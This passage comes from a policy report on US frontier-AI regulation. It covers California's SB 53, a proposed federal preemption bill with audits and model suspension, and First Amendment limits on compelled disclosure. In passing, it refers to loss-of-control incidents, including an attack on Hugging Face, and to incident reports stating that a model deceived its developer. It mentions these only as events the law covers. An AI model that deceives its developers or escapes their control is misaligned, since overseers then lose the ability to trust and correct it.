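In exchange, the July bill would create federal powers stronger than any of the three states has. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 does not do. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days.

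The bill would require two kinds of audit. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework, much as Illinois will require. A "very large" developer would also have to retain an organization licensed by the Under Secretary to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh their catastrophic risks. That organization could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer is "very large" if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. OpenAI and Anthropic easily pass the revenue test.

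The federal fines would be up to $1 million per violation per day. If a developer skipped a promised biological-weapons test and left the model in use for 90 days, it could owe $90 million if a court treated the breach as continuing. That is 90 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal penalties, so California's Attorney General might no longer be able to enforce SB 53 but could enforce a more powerful law instead.

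The bill's preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish frameworks and hire auditors. This weakness means states might be unable to enforce their own framework rules for up to a year before the federal ones apply.

### Whether general consumer-protection suits would survive

Bonta's suit against OpenAI would probably survive the July bill. The UCL and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business, and the bill preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target" AI developers. The June draft would probably have left both in place too, because neither specifically regulates model development.

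Some uses of those laws would be at risk. The Attorney General could no longer use the UCL to enforce an SB 53 duty that federal law had displaced. OpenAI could also argue that a court order requiring outside audits or regular incident reports imposes a state duty on one of the three forbidden subjects. The state would reply that the order enforces a general law. An order to keep hacking tests off the internet would be at less legal risk, since it concerns how a company runs its tests and not what it discloses.

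### The argument over one national rule

The industry argues for preemption because companies need one standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and its chief executive, Matt Schruers, says inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That argument is fairly weak for frontier laws, which apply to a handful of developers and share a template. But these laws differ on deadlines and audits, and more states may add their own.

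Opponents worry about freezing the rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and then let courts resolve any direct conflicts. OpenAI takes a similar position. Lehane wrote that states should converge on common safeguards for Congress to adopt later, which he called "reverse federalism".

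The November elections made Congress less likely to override the state laws with a weak federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They also cite a Politico report that Trahan might advance her rewrite without Obernolte, who had not agreed to it. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trahan's version therefore needs Republican votes, and she may have to give up some of the protection for state laws to get them.

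### SB 53's own door to federal rules

SB 53 also defers to federal law, to a limited extent, on incident reporting. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on the subject if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standards then counts as complying with SB 53's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets them.

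The clause covers only incident reporting. A developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports, follow the framework and avoid false statements. Breaking the designated federal rule counts as a violation of SB 53, so California's Attorney General could still seek a penalty.

### How the First Amendment limits forced disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome of a case often depends on which of three tests the court chooses.

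The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws they review under this test. A stricter test for commercial speech, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the state to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, for example because a company has to give its opinion on a contested question, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The rule must then be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

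In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California (the Ninth Circuit) blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated content. The judges suggested a state could make a company publish its existing policies. But this law made companies address categories chosen by the state, such as hate speech and misinformation, and the court applied strict scrutiny. California later settled the case and gave up those requirements.

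The same court blocked another California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to "opine on" those risks. Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure controversial. Courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because experts disagreed about the danger. But the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones, although scientists disagreed about that too.

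### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of the data used to train their generative AI. xAI sued in late 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech, was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, but wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026)).

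Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare models. He also seemed inclined to call them factual and uncontroversial. Even so, he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, noting that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He decided it was too early to know whether California had required more disclosure than it needed.

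xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit is not known to have ruled. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime. The best case for the lenient test is in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which compares a training-data summary to an ingredient label. The brief relies on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, as showing that reports a company writes only because the law requires them can still be commercial speech. That would help SB 53, although a request to suspend the effect of *Stolfi* was pending in July.

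### An incident report, a risk assessment and a framework

No court is known to have applied these tests to SB 53, so we can only infer how its three main kinds of document would fare.

The incident report is the easiest disclosure to defend because it is short, mostly factual and confidential. California can argue that it is ordinary regulatory information that an agency needs to respond to an emergency. The developer's best objection is to the question of why the incident qualifies. To answer, the company may have to state that its model deceived it or materially increased catastrophic risk, and experts can disagree about both. A court that accepted this objection could strike out that question and keep the rest of the form.

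The requirement to publish a summary of a risk assessment is the most vulnerable to a court challenge. A developer would rely on the children's case and argue that California makes it give a public opinion, based on the state's definition of catastrophe, on whether its product might help kill more than 50 people. It could add that the state has a less intrusive option, because SB 53 already lets developers send their internal-use assessments to Cal OES confidentially.

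California's best answer is that a developer chooses its own tests and only has to report what it found. The number of hacking tasks a model completed is a fact, even if the conclusion that "the risk is low" is an opinion. The children's law also raised a censorship concern because it required companies to judge content written by other people, which a biological-weapons test does not involve. Customers have an obvious interest in the results, and a confidential report would not help them choose a model.

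The framework falls in between. The Ninth Circuit's remark about existing policies helps California, because a framework is the company's own account of how it works, and many developers published one before any law required it. But a developer could reply that SB 53 makes it address ten topics chosen by the state, much as the social media law made platforms address categories chosen by the state. The vagueness that makes SB 53 hard to enforce would help California here, because requiring a company to describe only how it "approaches" a risk does little to dictate the answer. New York's law goes further toward dictating the answer because it requires detail.

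The duty to follow the framework is safer from a First Amendment challenge than the duty to publish it, because the duty to follow regulates conduct. The First Amendment also gives little protection to a company that misleads customers about its product. But if a court struck down the duty to publish, a developer could withdraw its framework, and the state would have no promises to enforce.

### How the threats may affect enforcement now

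Either threat could make an attorney general reluctant to bring the first SB 53 case. This is an inference, since Bonta is not known to have cited either threat as his reason for suing OpenAI under older laws.

A developer sued for $1 million could respond by challenging the law's constitutionality. If the Ninth Circuit agreed that the disclosures were unconstitutional, California could lose the disclosure requirements as well as the fine. The ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits, but it would encourage challenges there. Bonta therefore has some reason to wait for the decision on AB 2013. If a case moved slowly, Congress could also end it before trial by barring the state from enforcing SB 53. The UCL is safer from both risks because it applies to all businesses and Bonta can use it against misleading statements.

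The drawback of waiting is that developers learn nothing about how a court would read their frameworks. Bonta could reduce the risk by choosing a narrow first case, such as a broken promise to run a particular test. OpenAI would also find it awkward to challenge a law it says it supports. xAI might be more willing, although it published its own frontier framework on 30 December 2025, around the time it sued over AB 2013.

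Legislators could also make the laws less vulnerable to court challenges. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to require facts instead of judgments and to connect those facts to products that people use. By that reasoning, a rule requiring a standard table of completed tests would be easier to defend in court than one requiring a paragraph on how a company approaches risk.
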